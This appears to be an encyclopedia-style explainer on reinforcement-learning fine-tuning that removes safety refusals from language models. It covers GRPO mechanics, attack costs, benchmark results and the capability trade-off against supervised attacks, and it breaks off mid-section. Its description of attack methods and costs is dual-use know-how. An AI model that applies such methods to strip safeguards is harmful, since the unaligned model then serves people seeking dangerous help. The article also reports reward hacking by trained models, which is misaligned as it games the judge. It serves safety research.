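# Harmful reinforcement-learning fine-tuning of reasoning models

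## What is harmful reinforcement-learning fine-tuning?

Harmful reinforcement-learning fine-tuning (harmful RL) is further training that makes a safety-trained language model comply with requests it used to refuse. The person running it supplies harmful requests and a way of scoring responses that gives the highest scores to those that comply. The training then makes high-scoring responses more likely. It doesn't require examples of harmful answers, unlike an older and better-studied attack that trains the model to copy such answers from a prepared dataset.

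### Safety alignment and refusal

A large language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software running it usually draws one at random according to those probabilities, so the same prompt can lead to different responses. The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that training adjusts.

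Developers first train a model on a very large body of text, which teaches it to continue almost any kind of text, including harmful kinds. Later training turns it into an assistant. Safety alignment is the part of this later training that makes the model refuse harmful requests and follow its developer's rules. For example, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI filtered hazardous biological material out of the initial training text for gpt-oss and then trained the model to refuse certain unsafe requests. Such filtering removes some knowledge, while refusal training mostly changes what the model does with the knowledge it has, by making the opening words of a refusal far more probable than those of an answer after a harmful prompt.

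Many current models are reasoning models, which developers have trained to write a chain of thought before the final answer. In it, the model breaks a problem into steps, tries approaches and checks them. If the model is safety-aligned, its chain of thought may also include reasoning about whether to refuse a request.

People get around a model's refusals in two broad ways. One is a jailbreak, a prompt worded so that the model complies despite its training. A jailbreak doesn't change the model, so the attacker has to use one for each new request. The other way is to change the model itself, which Russinovich, Cai and colleagues (2026) call "unalignment" in *GRP-Obliteration*. Some unalignment methods edit the parameters directly. Others use fine-tuning, a further and much shorter round of training after the developer's own. After successful unalignment, the model complies with harmful requests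 without any special wording.

### Copying answers and scoring answers

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model on prompts paired with answers. If π(y | x) is the probability that the model gives answer y to prompt x, training adjusts the parameters to minimize the average of −log π(y | x) over the dataset. This makes every token of the supplied answers more probable. Harmful SFT applies the same procedure to harmful requests paired with compliant answers. Russinovich and colleagues cite work going back to 2023 in which a few well-chosen pairs produced broad compliance.

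Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) point out in *HarmRLVR* that the attacker has to write those answers by hand or get them from another model that has no safeguards, and that either way takes effort.

Reinforcement learning trains a model on scores for its own responses instead of on supplied answers. The model responds to a prompt, the response receives a score, and training shifts the model toward responses that score well. Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* describes the reasoning model R1's training as trial and error, like a person working on a puzzle without instructions. For a mathematics problem, a program can score the response by checking the final answer. For open-ended requests, the scorer is usually a judge model, a second language model or classifier that reads the response and returns a number.

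The model being trained is called the policy, a response it samples is a rollout, and the response's score is the reward. Training aims to maximize the expected value of r(x, y), where r is the reward, x is a prompt from the training set and y is a response sampled from the current policy. Unlike SFT, where the dataset fixes the target in advance, reinforcement learning trains the model on its own output, which changes as the model changes.

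### One step of GRPO

Most studies of harmful RL use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced while training a model for mathematics. GRPO is a policy-gradient method, a training rule that raises the probability of sampled responses that earned more reward than a baseline and lowers the probability of the others. GRPO's baseline is the average reward of several responses to the same prompt.

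*TokenBuncher* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides a step of such training into rollout, reward, advantage and update. Suppose the prompt is a request the model normally refuses, and the software samples four responses. Three are refusals and one complies. The judge model gives the compliant response a reward of 1 and each refusal a reward of 0.

The advantage of a response measures how far its reward lies above or below the baseline:

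advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

The mean of 1, 0, 0 and 0 is 0.25. The compliant response is 0.75 above the mean, and each refusal is 0.25 below it. The squares of these distances average 0.1875, so the standard deviation is the square root of that, 0.433. The compliant response therefore has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = 1.73, and each refusal has an advantage of −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. Some software divides the sum of squares by three instead of four. *OR Else* (2026), a paper on training objectives, points this out among other differences in convention. Dividing by three gives a standard deviation of 0.5 and advantages of 1.5 and −0.5, so their signs don't change.

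The update makes the tokens of the compliant response more probable and those of the refusals less probable, in proportion to the advantages. All the tokens in a response share one advantage, so GRPO does not single out the sentence that earned the reward. Huang, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Bait*, give a simplified form of the objective, which is the SFT objective applied to the model's own responses, with each response weighted by its advantage. Here the compliant response has a weight of 1.73, and the three refusals have negative weights, which push the model away from them.

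A limit called clipping keeps any single update small, so large changes in behavior have to build up over many steps. The software compares each token's new probability with its probability under the version of the model that produced the sample. Once the ratio leaves a narrow band, pushing it further out no longer improves the objective. *DAPO* (2025), a paper from ByteDance and Tsinghua University on training reasoning models, gives an example in which the band extends 20 percent in either direction, so a token with a probability of 0.01 can rise to about 0.012 before the limit takes hold.

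The changes from each training step can build up because they affect the responses sampled next. Once the model complies with harmful requests a little more often, later groups contain more compliant responses for training to reinforce. The following example uses four responses with rewards of 1 or 0.

| Compliant responses in the group | Mean reward | Standard deviation | Advantage of each compliant response | Advantage of each refusal |
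|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | none in the group | 0 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.433 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.500 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.433 | 0.58 | −1.73 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | none in the group |

A lone compliant response gets the strongest push of any, and a lone surviving refusal gets the strongest push downward.

The first and last rows need a word of explanation. When all four rewards are equal, every response sits exactly at the mean and the standard deviation is zero, so the formula asks for zero divided by zero. *SCOPE-RL* (2026), another paper on training reasoning models, follows the common practice of setting all the advantages in such a group to zero. Other implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator, which comes to the same thing. Zero advantages mean that the rewards from that group contribute nothing to the update, whether the four responses were all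 refusals or all compliant. (A separate penalty term, if the training includes one, can still move the parameters.)

Harmful RL therefore needs a model that at least occasionally does something the judge scores higher than its usual refusal. If a model complies with a given request 5 percent of the time, about 19 percent of groups of four will include at least one compliant response, and the rest will contain only refusals. This requirement is easier to meet when the judge grades on a scale, because two refusals can get different scores. *Fight Fire with Fire* (Cao, 2025) gives an example in which a flat refusal scored 0 on a harmfulness scale of 0 to 10, while a refusal that went on to offer some general tips scored 2. That difference is enough to produce nonzero advantages before the model has complied with any request.

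### Response entropy and KL divergence

How often a group contains such differences depends on how varied the model's responses are. Response entropy is the standard measure of that variety. At a single position in the text, the entropy of the model's next-token distribution is

H = −Σ p(v) log p(v)

where p(v) is the probability of token v and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The entropy of a response is the average of H over its positions. With natural logarithms, two equally likely tokens give an entropy of 0.69. If one of the two has a probability of 0.99 and the other 0.01, the entropy falls to 0.06, and if one token is certain it is zero. A model with very low entropy on some prompt writes nearly the same response each time, and Feng and colleagues base a defense on the uniform groups that result.

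KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. For distributions p and q over the same tokens it is

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(v) log [p(v) / q(v)]

The divergence is zero when the two distributions agree everywhere and positive otherwise. Suppose the original model begins its reply to a particular request with a refusing word 90 percent of the time and a complying word 10 percent of the time, and training changes both probabilities to 50 percent. The divergence of the new distribution from the old is then 0.51, while that of the old from the new is 0.37. The order therefore matters, and papers differ in which one they use.

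The original GRPO subtracts from its objective a multiple of the KL divergence between the policy and a reference model, normally a frozen copy of the model from the start of training. This penalty is meant to stop the policy from drifting too far as it learns to increase reward. *DAPO* omits the penalty on the grounds that a model learning to write long chains of thought has to move far from its starting point anyway. In harmful RL, the reference is the safety-aligned model, so the penalty discourages the loss of refusals, as Liu and colleagues observe. It also discourages any other change in the model's behavior, including damage to its abilities.

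Three other algorithms recur in the experiments, and they differ from GRPO mainly in the baseline:

- Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) is older than GRPO. It trains a second network, the value model, to predict how much reward to expect, and measures advantage against that prediction. The value model is typically as large as the policy, an expense that GRPO avoids.
- Reinforce Leave-One-Out (RLOO) samples a group, as GRPO does, but compares each response with the average of the others and does not divide by the standard deviation. In the example above, the compliant response would have an advantage of 1 and each refusal one of −0.33.
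- REINFORCE++ samples a single response to each prompt and normalizes rewards across the whole batch of prompts. A refusal can then have a negative advantage simply because responses to other prompts scored higher.

Feng and colleagues test all four algorithms and note that, in each, the advantage steers the model toward the rollouts that received higher rewards.

### Changing only what the training rewards

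These algorithms sample responses, compute advantages and update the model in the same way whatever the reward represents. Developers use GRPO to make models more helpful and better behaved, but Microsoft (2026), in a plain-language account of experiments by Russinovich and colleagues, explains that the same technique has the opposite effect when the judge gives higher scores to responses that carry out a harmful request directly and in detail, and lower scores to cautious responses and refusals. Cao concludes that any reinforcement-learning method for language models can be used this way, because they all optimize whatever reward they are given.

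An attacker therefore needs only some harmful prompts and a judge that can distinguish compliance from refusal. The prompts are easy to write, and researchers have published many of them for safety testing. The judge doesn't need to be able to write a harmful answer itself. Feng and colleagues used a classifier trained on safe and unsafe question-and-answer pairs. Classifiers of this sort are also used for content moderation, where a high score would be a reason to block a response.

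The model under attack generates the answers itself, so the attacker doesn't need a second, unrestricted model to write a dataset. This also limits the attack. A reward can make an existing behavior more frequent and refine it over many rounds of sampling, but the prompts and scores contain no recipe or technique for the model to copy. Feng and colleagues describe the attacker's aim as unlocking and amplifying behavior already inherent in the model. Wallace and colleagues accordingly treat removing refusals and raising dangerous capabilities as two different kinds of malicious training. To raise capabilities, they gathered specialist data and trained the model to use tools.

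### Open weights and training services

An attacker can run harmful RL in two settings, and the difference between them decides who is in a position to stop it.

An open-weight model, such as Llama, Qwen or DeepSeek-R1, is one whose parameters anyone can download and change. The attacker runs the entire fine-tuning process on hardware they choose and can alter any part of it, including any safeguard that operates during training. A developer can build in resistance before release, or decide not to release the model, but cannot recall copies already in circulation. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, Wallace and colleagues studied what a determined attacker could make of it. They gave extra weight to how much harmful capability the model would add to existing technology, because a developer has no meaningful way to intervene after release.

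Studies assume quite different attackers. Wallace and colleagues assume a technically expert group that has strong training infrastructure and a computing budget in the millions of dollars but can't build a comparable model from scratch. Feng and colleagues assume an attacker who wants to remove the safeguards cheaply and has enough computing power to fine-tune a model but not to repeat its post-training. A defense that holds against this attacker may not hold against the better-resourced group.

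The other setting is RL-as-a-service, in which a company runs reinforcement learning on a model it hosts, using the customer's prompts and reward function. OpenAI, Amazon and Thinking Machines (with Tinker) sell services of this kind. Huang and colleagues use Tinker as the basis for describing which party controls each part of the process.

| Part of the process | Open weights | RL-as-a-service |
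|---|---|---|
| Choosing the prompts | Attacker | Customer |
| Sampling the responses | Attacker | Provider |
| Scoring the responses | Attacker | Customer |
| Updating the parameters | Attacker | Provider |
| Running the finished model | Attacker | Provider |

The customer never handles the parameters but controls the two things that harmful RL requires. In the arrangement that Huang and colleagues describe, the customer's own software scores the responses, so the provider receives a number for each response without seeing the rule that produced it. Unlike the developer of an open-weight model, the provider can add or revise safeguards at any time before, during or after a training run, and it also carries out the update on which the attack depends.

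A customer may also do this by accident. Huang and colleagues consider users with no bad intent whose prompts or reward function happen to weaken a model's safety alignment. A company that sells training may find it hard to tell accidental from deliberate harm at first.

### From reversed preferences to GRPO attacks

Reinforcement learning became a standard part of safety alignment through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model then trains against that reward model. Early concerns were about corrupted feedback. In *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied an attacker who flips some of the preference labels, exploiting the fact that feedback often comes from anonymous contributors. Such an attacker tampers with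 someone else's training and has only partial influence over the reward.

In harmful RL, the attacker sets the reward directly. Liu and colleagues credit Rosati and colleagues (2024) with first exploring this in *Defending Against Reverse Preference Attacks Is Difficult*. By Liu and colleagues' account, Rosati and colleagues trained models toward unsafe behavior with PPO and Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), found that the result could be more destructive than harmful SFT, and showed that defenses built against supervised attacks often failed. DPO trains on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, so an attacker who uses it still has to supply harmful answers. Only methods that sample and score new responses, such as PPO and GRPO, remove this requirement.

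The spread of GRPO made harmful RL fine-tuning much easier to try. DeepSeek used the algorithm to train R1, which it released in January 2025. In Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025), one researcher said that almost all of that year's reinforcement-learning work on language models might have been inspired by R1. In May 2025, Cao presented a GRPO attack covering biochemical hazards and cybercrime, and proposed a defense. In August, OpenAI disclosed that Wallace and colleagues had trained its own model, gpt-oss, with reinforcement learning that rewarded it for complying with unsafe prompts. Tests that included the resulting version informed the decision to release gpt-oss. In October, Liu and colleagues compared harmful RL and harmful SFT across five open-weight models.

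In 2026, Russinovich and colleagues at Microsoft reduced the training material to a single prompt. Feng and colleagues, also in 2026, compared the two kinds of attack under matched computing budgets and built a defense based on response entropy. That same year, Huang and colleagues carried out the attack on Tinker, a commercial service, where removing a model's safety alignment cost as little as $20.

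## How easily does it remove refusals?

Researchers have used harmful RL to remove refusals from nearly twenty open-weight models with 3 billion to 120 billion parameters. Some used a few thousand harmful prompts, some used a few dozen, and one group needed only one.

To measure the loss of refusals, researchers give the trained model a benchmark (a fixed set of harmful prompts) and have a judge model score the responses. Some studies report the average score, while others report an attack success rate, the percentage of prompts that get a response the judge classifies as harmful. Judges differ considerably in which responses they classify as harmful.

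### The main experiments

Cao attacked three models with requests about biochemical hazards and cybercrime, and a judge model rated the responses from 0 to 10. Cao reports in summary that ratings rose from 0–2 to 7–9 within 50 training steps, using as few as one to five prompts, but the detailed results are less uniform.

| Training steps | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Ministral-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
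| 0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| 20 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 5.8 |
| 50 | 8.9 | 2.5 | 8.4 |
| 100 | 8.0 | 4.8 | 8.9 |
| 200 | 9.0 | 7.9 | 7.3 |

Two of the models had lost their refusals by step 50, but Qwen2.5-7B had barely changed by then and reached a comparable rating only at step 200. The judge applied the same criteria as the reward, so the ratings show that training achieved its own objective, which is weaker evidence than a rating from an independent judge. One response that Cao prints, from an undefended model after 185 steps, is a string of repeated phrases with no usable content.

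Liu and colleagues used reinforcement learning to fine-tune five models on 64 prompts covering 16 categories of harm. The models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, were Llama-3, Llama-3.1, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and a Llama model that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of R1. They tested the fine-tuned models on 820 prompts from two other benchmarks, AdvBench and HEx-PHI, and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini rated the harmfulness of each response from 1 to 5. The mean score rose from 1.65 to 4.94, and the attack success rate, which counted only responses rated 5, rose from 8.87 to 96.01 percent.

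The R1-based model raises the starting average. It had no dedicated safety training and gave fully harmful responses to 29 percent of the prompts before the attack, while the other four models gave them to between 2 and 6 percent. After the attack, all five gave fully harmful responses to between 94 and 98 percent. Liu and colleagues also tried four established jailbreaks on Llama-3. The best succeeded on 70 percent of prompts, compared with 97 percent for harmful RL.

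Russinovich and colleagues reduced the training material further. They attacked fifteen models of 7 to 20 billion parameters, from six families. In one version of the experiment, they trained each model on a single prompt, which asked for a fake news article that could cause panic. The table shows the results for this version, averaged over the fifteen models.

| Benchmark | Prompts | Judge | Before (%) | After (%) |
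|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorry-Bench | 450 | A fine-tuned Mistral-7B | 43 | 92 |
| HarmBench (validation set) | 100 | LlamaGuard-3-8B | 25 | 90 |
| AdvBench | 520 | LlamaGuard-3-8B | 12 | 89 |
| JailbreakBench | 100 | LlamaGuard-3-8B | 17 | 86 |
| StrongREJECT | 313 | StrongREJECT's own evaluator | 14 | 59 |

The StrongREJECT evaluator grades responses on a scale from 0 to 1, so a response that complies but offers little can earn partial credit. This is probably much of the reason the figure in the last row is lower. The gap is widest for GPT-OSS-20B, the smaller of OpenAI's two open-weight models. Training on one prompt raised its score from 13 to 93 percent on Sorry-Bench, but only from 0 to 46 percent on StrongREJECT.

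Training on more prompts made little difference overall. Russinovich and colleagues multiply the attack success rate by the share of general ability that the model retains, so attacks that damage the model score lower. By this measure, training on one prompt scored 79 percent and training on a full set of prompts scored 81 percent. Abliteration, which edits the parameters directly to suppress refusal, scored 69 percent.

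Wallace and colleagues reduced the refusal rate of gpt-oss-120b, the largest model in these studies, to near 0 percent on unsafe prompts. They give few details of the test, and a refusal rate doesn't measure how harmful the model's answers were. They also gave the same kind of training to o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model, as part of a comparison of biological knowledge. Huang and colleagues used a commercial training service to remove most refusals from GPT-OSS-20B.

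### Why one prompt can be enough

Harmful RL samples new responses at every step, so a single prompt provides far more training material than in supervised training. For example, sampling ten responses at each of 50 steps produces 500 scored responses from one prompt.

Liu and colleagues measured how the number of prompts affects Llama-3's attack success rate, which was about 2 percent before training.

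| Training prompts | Attack success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| 10 | 89.10 |
| 20 | 91.40 |
| 43 | 93.87 |
| 64 | 96.86 |
| 314 | 98.15 |

The first ten prompts account for most of the effect. The choice of prompts and judge mattered little. When Liu and colleagues used a different model as the judge that supplied the reward, the success rate fell only from 97 to 94 percent. Russinovich and colleagues took their training prompts from a different benchmark and got similar results on all three models they tried.

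Repeated sampling explains how a model learns to comply with the prompt it trains on, but not why it then answers questions about fraud or malware. For compliance to spread this way, refusal must be a behavior shared across many kinds of request, so that weakening it for one kind weakens it for others.

Some evidence for this comes from models' activations, the lists of numbers that each layer produces as a model reads a prompt. Researchers can compare the activations for harmful and harmless prompts to find the directions in which they differ. *Fool's Gold* (2026), a paper on defending open-weight models, cites a finding by Arditi and colleagues that removing a small number of these directions stops a model from refusing. Russinovich and colleagues used one set of prompts to identify four such directions in Gemma2-9B. When they removed these directions while the model responded to 42 other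 prompts, its refusal rate fell from 100 to 28.6 percent.

If a few directions produce most refusals, training on any one harmful request could weaken them all. But *Fool's Gold* also cites later analyses that found more dimensions to refusal in newer models, including components specific to one category of harm. If so, training on one category should weaken refusals across many others, though not quite equally.

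### Spread across categories of harm

In *Behind Harmful Compliance*, Kabir and Tiganj (2026) trained separate copies of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, each on eight prompts from one of six categories: criminal activities, deception, fundamental rights, privacy, security risks, and violence and extremism. They then tested every copy on 16 categories, with GPT-4o-mini rating the responses from 1 to 5.

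The average rating was about 4.6. Copies scored only slightly higher on the category they had trained on than on the others. The activations of copies trained on different categories were also more similar to one another than to the original model's, as one would expect if all the copies had changed in roughly the same way.

The main exception was the model trained on privacy prompts, whose compliance spread less widely. This exception concerns the category used for training, so it doesn't show that privacy requests are especially hard to unlock. It could also be due to the particular prompts or chance rather than to privacy itself, because eight prompts are a small sample and Kabir and Tiganj did not have the computing power to repeat their runs with different random seeds.

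The single-prompt experiment is a harder test of the same idea. Before training, GPT-OSS-20B refused nearly everything in most of Sorry-Bench's categories. After training on the fake-news prompt, it complied with at least 60 percent of the requests in each of the 44 categories that Russinovich and colleagues plot, including violent crime and terrorism. The overall pattern is clear, though the figures for individual categories are rough because each has only about ten prompts.

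Russinovich and colleagues also attacked an image generator, a version of Stable Diffusion 2.1 that other researchers had trained to avoid unsafe images. They fine-tuned it on 200 prompts for sexual content, and the share of harmful images in that category rose from 56 percent to nearly 90 percent. Fine-tuning on only ten prompts had a similar effect. The increases for violent and disturbing images were smaller and less consistent.

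They suggest that a text model already has broad knowledge behind its refusals, so removing the refusals exposes all of it at once. Safety training of an image model may instead suppress some of the concepts themselves, which the model would have to relearn one category at a time. They did not test this explanation. The results also come from one image model, and the same classifier supplied the reward and judged the images.

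It is less clear what the shared change in a text model is. Russinovich and colleagues asked Gemma3-12B to rate the harmfulness of 100 requests from 0 to 9, before and after training on the single prompt. The average fell from 7.97 to 5.96, and the rating dropped for 93 percent of the requests. They suggest that training altered a general notion of harmfulness. Kabir and Tiganj also asked their models to judge harmful requests. After training, the models still identified policy violations about as well as the original models did, even though they complied with the same requests when asked directly. The two groups used different models and different questions, so both results could be right. In either case, a model can stop refusing harmful requests while still recognizing, at least partly, that they are harmful.

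### What an attack costs

Feng and colleagues give the clearest account of how much computing time reinforcement-learning attacks take. Their attacks on Qwen2.5-3B, Qwen2.5-7B and Ministral-8B took 1.33, 1.67 and 1.83 GPU-hours respectively, where one GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for an hour. With two processors, each attack finished in under an hour. Supervised attacks on the same models took a similar amount of computing time, between 1.00 and 1.83 GPU-hours.

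An attacker who wants an unrestricted model can also take a base model that has had no safety training and teach it to follow instructions. Feng and colleagues list three published projects that trained models this way.

| Training | Model size (parameters) | GPU-hours | Processor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful RL | 3–8 billion | 1.33–1.83 | H200 |
| Tulu 3 | 8 billion | 500 | H100 |
| InfinityInstruct | 7 billion | 1,024 | H100 |
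| Orca | 13 billion | 2,560 | A100 |

They put the difference at roughly 270 to 1,400 times. The exact ratio isn't reliable, because the H200 is newer and faster than the other two processors and Orca is a larger model. Correcting for this would narrow the gap, but an attack would still take a small fraction of the compute that the alternative does. It can also be done without data-center hardware, since Cao ran all of the experiments on four consumer graphics cards.

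These figures cover a successful run but not the search for settings that work. Russinovich and colleagues adjusted their settings for each model family to avoid damaging general ability, and Wallace and colleagues also mention some tuning. An attacker new to a model should expect to need several runs, but at under two GPU-hours each, the total cost is still low.

Restoring the refusals was much harder than removing them in the one attempt that Liu and colleagues report. They trained the attacked Llama-3 on the same 64 prompts with the reward reversed, so that refusing scored highest. The attack success rate fell only from 96.86 to 96.48 percent, while the model's average rating on ordinary tasks dropped from 7.73 to 2.73 out of 10. The same reversed training cut the attack success rate of the R1-based model, which had never had dedicated safety training, from 29 percent to below 1 percent.

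Liu and colleagues conclude that safety alignment is a surface-level constraint that simply reversing the reward cannot restore. Another possible reason reversal fails is that a model that almost always complies produces very few refusals for GRPO to reinforce. Under either explanation, other methods, such as supervised training on refusals, might still restore them.

### Which models resisted more

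Results vary less between models than between tests. Qwen2.5-7B kept refusing longest in Cao's experiment, but in Liu and colleagues' experiment it lost its refusals about as completely as the others, and Qwen3-8B was the most resistant. The attack success rate against Qwen3-8B reached 84 percent with the number of sampled responses per prompt that had been enough for Llama-3, and 94 percent with more. Liu and colleagues attribute Qwen3-8B's resistance to its chain of thought.

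Russinovich and colleagues trained fifteen models on one prompt, and none was consistently resistant. Gemma3-12B had the lowest Sorry-Bench score, at 76 percent, but its StrongREJECT score of 64 percent was above the group's average. GPT-OSS-20B had the lowest StrongREJECT score but one of the highest AdvBench scores. A developer therefore could not safely rely on a single low score.

### How far the scores agree

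All five groups that attacked small open-weight models included Qwen2.5-7B, so comparing their results can show how much the choice of test and judge matters. Feng and colleagues trained the model on 4,000 prompts. The results from Russinovich and colleagues are for the single-prompt version.

| Study | Test | Judge and measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cao | Biochemical and cybercrime requests | The attack's own criteria, 0–10 | 0.0 | 7.9 |
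| Liu and colleagues | AdvBench | GPT-4o-mini, share rated 5 out of 5 | 0% | 97% |
| Russinovich and colleagues | AdvBench | LlamaGuard-3-8B, share harmful | 0% | 78% |
| Russinovich and colleagues | HarmBench (100 prompts) | LlamaGuard-3-8B, share harmful | 11% | 88% |
| Feng and colleagues | HarmBench (400 prompts) | BeaverDam-7B, share unsafe | 8% | 45% |
| Feng and colleagues | HarmBench (400 prompts) | Llama-3.1-70B, 0–10 | 4.2 | 9.0 |
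| Russinovich and colleagues | StrongREJECT | Its own evaluator, graded | 9% | 50% |
| Feng and colleagues | StrongREJECT | BeaverDam-7B, share unsafe | 6% | 79% |
| Kabir and Tiganj | HarmBench and BabyBLUE | Share compliant | 24% | 74% |

On HarmBench, the single-prompt attack looks about twice as effective as the one by Feng and colleagues, but on StrongREJECT, Feng and colleagues' attack looks more effective. The two studies used different judges on both benchmarks and different numbers of prompts on HarmBench, so neither comparison shows which attack removed more refusals. Even within Feng and colleagues' study, the results from two judges give different impressions of the same attacked model. BeaverDam-7B, a classifier that applies fixed moderation rules, classified 45 percent of the model's HarmBench responses as unsafe, while Llama-3.1-70B gave them an average rating of 9 out of 10.

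High scores can also overstate the danger. Feng and colleagues observed reward hacking, in which the model learns to write responses that the reward model scores highly but that people would not consider dangerous, so they evaluated the results with different judges from the one used in training. Kabir and Tiganj checked whether compliant responses were also valid. For Qwen2.5-7B, compliance rose to 74 percent of prompts, but only 56 percent of prompts produced a response that was both compliant and valid. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 81 and 66 percent. Both models also became far more likely to invent facts about things that don't exist.

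The studies also differ in when they stopped training. Liu and colleagues report each model at its most harmful point, which favors the attacker, whereas Cao's table gives results at fixed steps in each run. Percentages from different papers therefore can't be used to rank attacks or to estimate how many prompts a given level of harm requires. Still, every judge recorded a large increase for this model, whichever group had trained it. However, gpt-oss-120b is the only model with reported scores that has more than 20 billion parameters.

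## Does it keep more ability than supervised attacks do?

In most published comparisons, harmful RL preserves more ability than supervised attacks do. It usually leaves a model about as good at mathematics, programming and general knowledge as before, while harmful SFT often makes it noticeably worse. The size of the difference against a well-designed supervised attack is much less certain, because several of the supervised attacks in these comparisons were probably weaker than they could have been.

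An attacker who wants help with a difficult task needs a model that can still do it. Other ways around refusals often make the model less capable. *Jailbreak-Tuning* (2025), a paper on supervised attacks, cites an evaluation of 38 jailbreak prompts in which only two worked well while leaving the model reasonably capable, and even those two reduced its abilities somewhat.

### The comparison under similar compute

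Feng and colleagues ran the most direct test, released in August 2025 and published at a security conference in November 2026. They attacked Qwen2.5-3B, Qwen2.5-7B and Ministral-8B with both harmful RL and supervised fine-tuning (SFT), using similar amounts of computing time. The outcome of SFT depends heavily on the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the parameters, so they ran SFT at three rates. They ran harmful RL only at the lowest of the three.

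They measured ability on GSM8K (grade-school word problems), MATH (harder mathematics problems) and MMLU-Pro (multiple-choice questions from 14 disciplines). The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B. The harmful score is the percentage of responses that the classifier BeaverDam-7B labeled unsafe, and the last three columns give the percentage of correct answers.

| Attack on Qwen2.5-7B | Harmful score, HarmBench | Harmful score, StrongREJECT | GSM8K | MATH | MMLU-Pro |
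|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.8 | 5.8 | 89.4 | 70.4 | 57.2 |
| Harmful SFT, lowest rate | 22.8 | 30.0 | 87.6 | 70.8 | 57.1 |
| Harmful SFT, middle rate | 38.3 | 65.5 | 33.2 | 61.0 | 49.6 |
| Harmful SFT, highest rate | 44.0 | 68.1 | 49.4 | 52.6 | 45.8 |
| Harmful RL | 45.0 | 78.6 | 89.2 | 72.4 | 57.1 |

At the lowest learning rate, harmful SFT preserved the model's ability, but 70 percent of its responses to StrongREJECT prompts were still safe. At the middle rate, the harmful score more than doubled, but GSM8K accuracy fell from 89.4 to 33.2 percent. An attacker using SFT on this model therefore had to trade ability for compliance. Harmful RL avoided this tradeoff, with the highest harmful scores in the table and ability scores within two points of the original model's.

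The GSM8K and MATH scores each come from 500 problems, so chance alone can easily move them by a point or two. The gap between 89.2 percent after harmful RL and 87.6 percent after SFT at the lowest learning rate is only eight problems. At that learning rate, the two attacks preserved nearly the same amount of ability but weakened refusals to different degrees.

Qwen2.5-3B showed a similar pattern. Its GSM8K accuracy fell from 81.0 to 78.8 percent after harmful RL, and to 74.8, 36.4 and 40.0 percent after SFT at the three learning rates. Ministral-8B fits the pattern less well. SFT at the lowest learning rate raised its StrongREJECT score to 69 percent, about as high as the other SFT runs did. The model lost about three points on MATH and four on MMLU-Pro, but its GSM8K accuracy did not fall. Harmful RL still did better, with a StrongREJECT score of 84 percent and no loss greater than about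 one point. But an attacker who chose the right learning rate for this model would have given up fairly little by using SFT instead.

Feng and colleagues also repeated the attacks on Qwen2.5-7B with LoRA, which freezes the original parameters and trains a small set of added ones. LoRA limits how much the model can change, but it only partly protected the model from the damage done by SFT. At the middle learning rate of the earlier runs, GSM8K accuracy after SFT was 49.6 percent with LoRA, compared with 33.2 percent without it. A higher learning rate lowered the accuracy to 35.0 percent and raised the StrongREJECT score only from 64 to 66 percent. Harmful RL with LoRA reached 78 percent on StrongREJECT and kept GSM8K accuracy at 87.8 percent.

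### Harmful questions that need expert knowledge

A model that does well on school mathematics may still be of little help with a harmful task that requires specialist knowledge. Feng and colleagues built the WMDP-evil benchmark to measure ability on such tasks. It is based on WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Many of those questions are harmless as worded, and safety-trained models answer them.

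Feng and colleagues had another language model rewrite each question so that the person asking states a malicious purpose, while the correct answer stays the same. In one example, a question about the best encryption for an office network becomes a question from someone breaking into an embassy's network. They kept only the rewritten questions that OpenAI's moderation system flagged as harmful.

| Model | Before (%) | Best harmful SFT run (%) | Harmful RL (%) |
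|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 16.5 | 42.3 | 50.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.0 | 52.1 | 65.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B with LoRA | 15.0 | 50.9 | 55.0 |
| Ministral-8B | 14.6 | 29.8 | 50.1 |

Feng and colleagues conclude that harmful RL makes models much more proficient at complex harmful tasks. The scores support a weaker claim, because they combine knowledge with willingness to answer. Each question has four options, so random guessing would score 25 percent. The original models scored about 15 percent, which suggests that they refused many questions. A model that answers 30 percent of the questions and gets half of those right would score 15 percent. If training makes it answer every question with the same accuracy, its score rises to 50 percent even though it has learned nothing.

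The same problem affects the comparison with SFT. The gentlest SFT run on Qwen2.5-7B scored only 30.4 percent on WMDP-evil, but that model remained the most likely to refuse. The run at the highest rate scored 11.8 percent, lower than before the attack, although the model complied with most StrongREJECT prompts. This model may often have failed to pick any of the four options.

MMLU-Pro gives a rough check of ability, since a model has little reason to refuse its questions. The Qwen2.5-7B model trained with SFT at the middle rate scored 7.5 points below the one trained with harmful RL on MMLU-Pro, and 13 points below it on WMDP-evil. At least part of the WMDP-evil gap is therefore probably a real difference in ability. Testing the attacked models on the original, neutral wording of the WMDP-evil questions would show how much of it is.

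### Results from other groups

Liu and colleagues compared harmful RL with a supervised attack on five models. Both attacks used the same 64 prompts, and the answers for the supervised attack came from an unrestricted 27-billion-parameter model. They averaged accuracy over GSM8K and two text-classification tests, and attack success over AdvBench and HEx-PHI.

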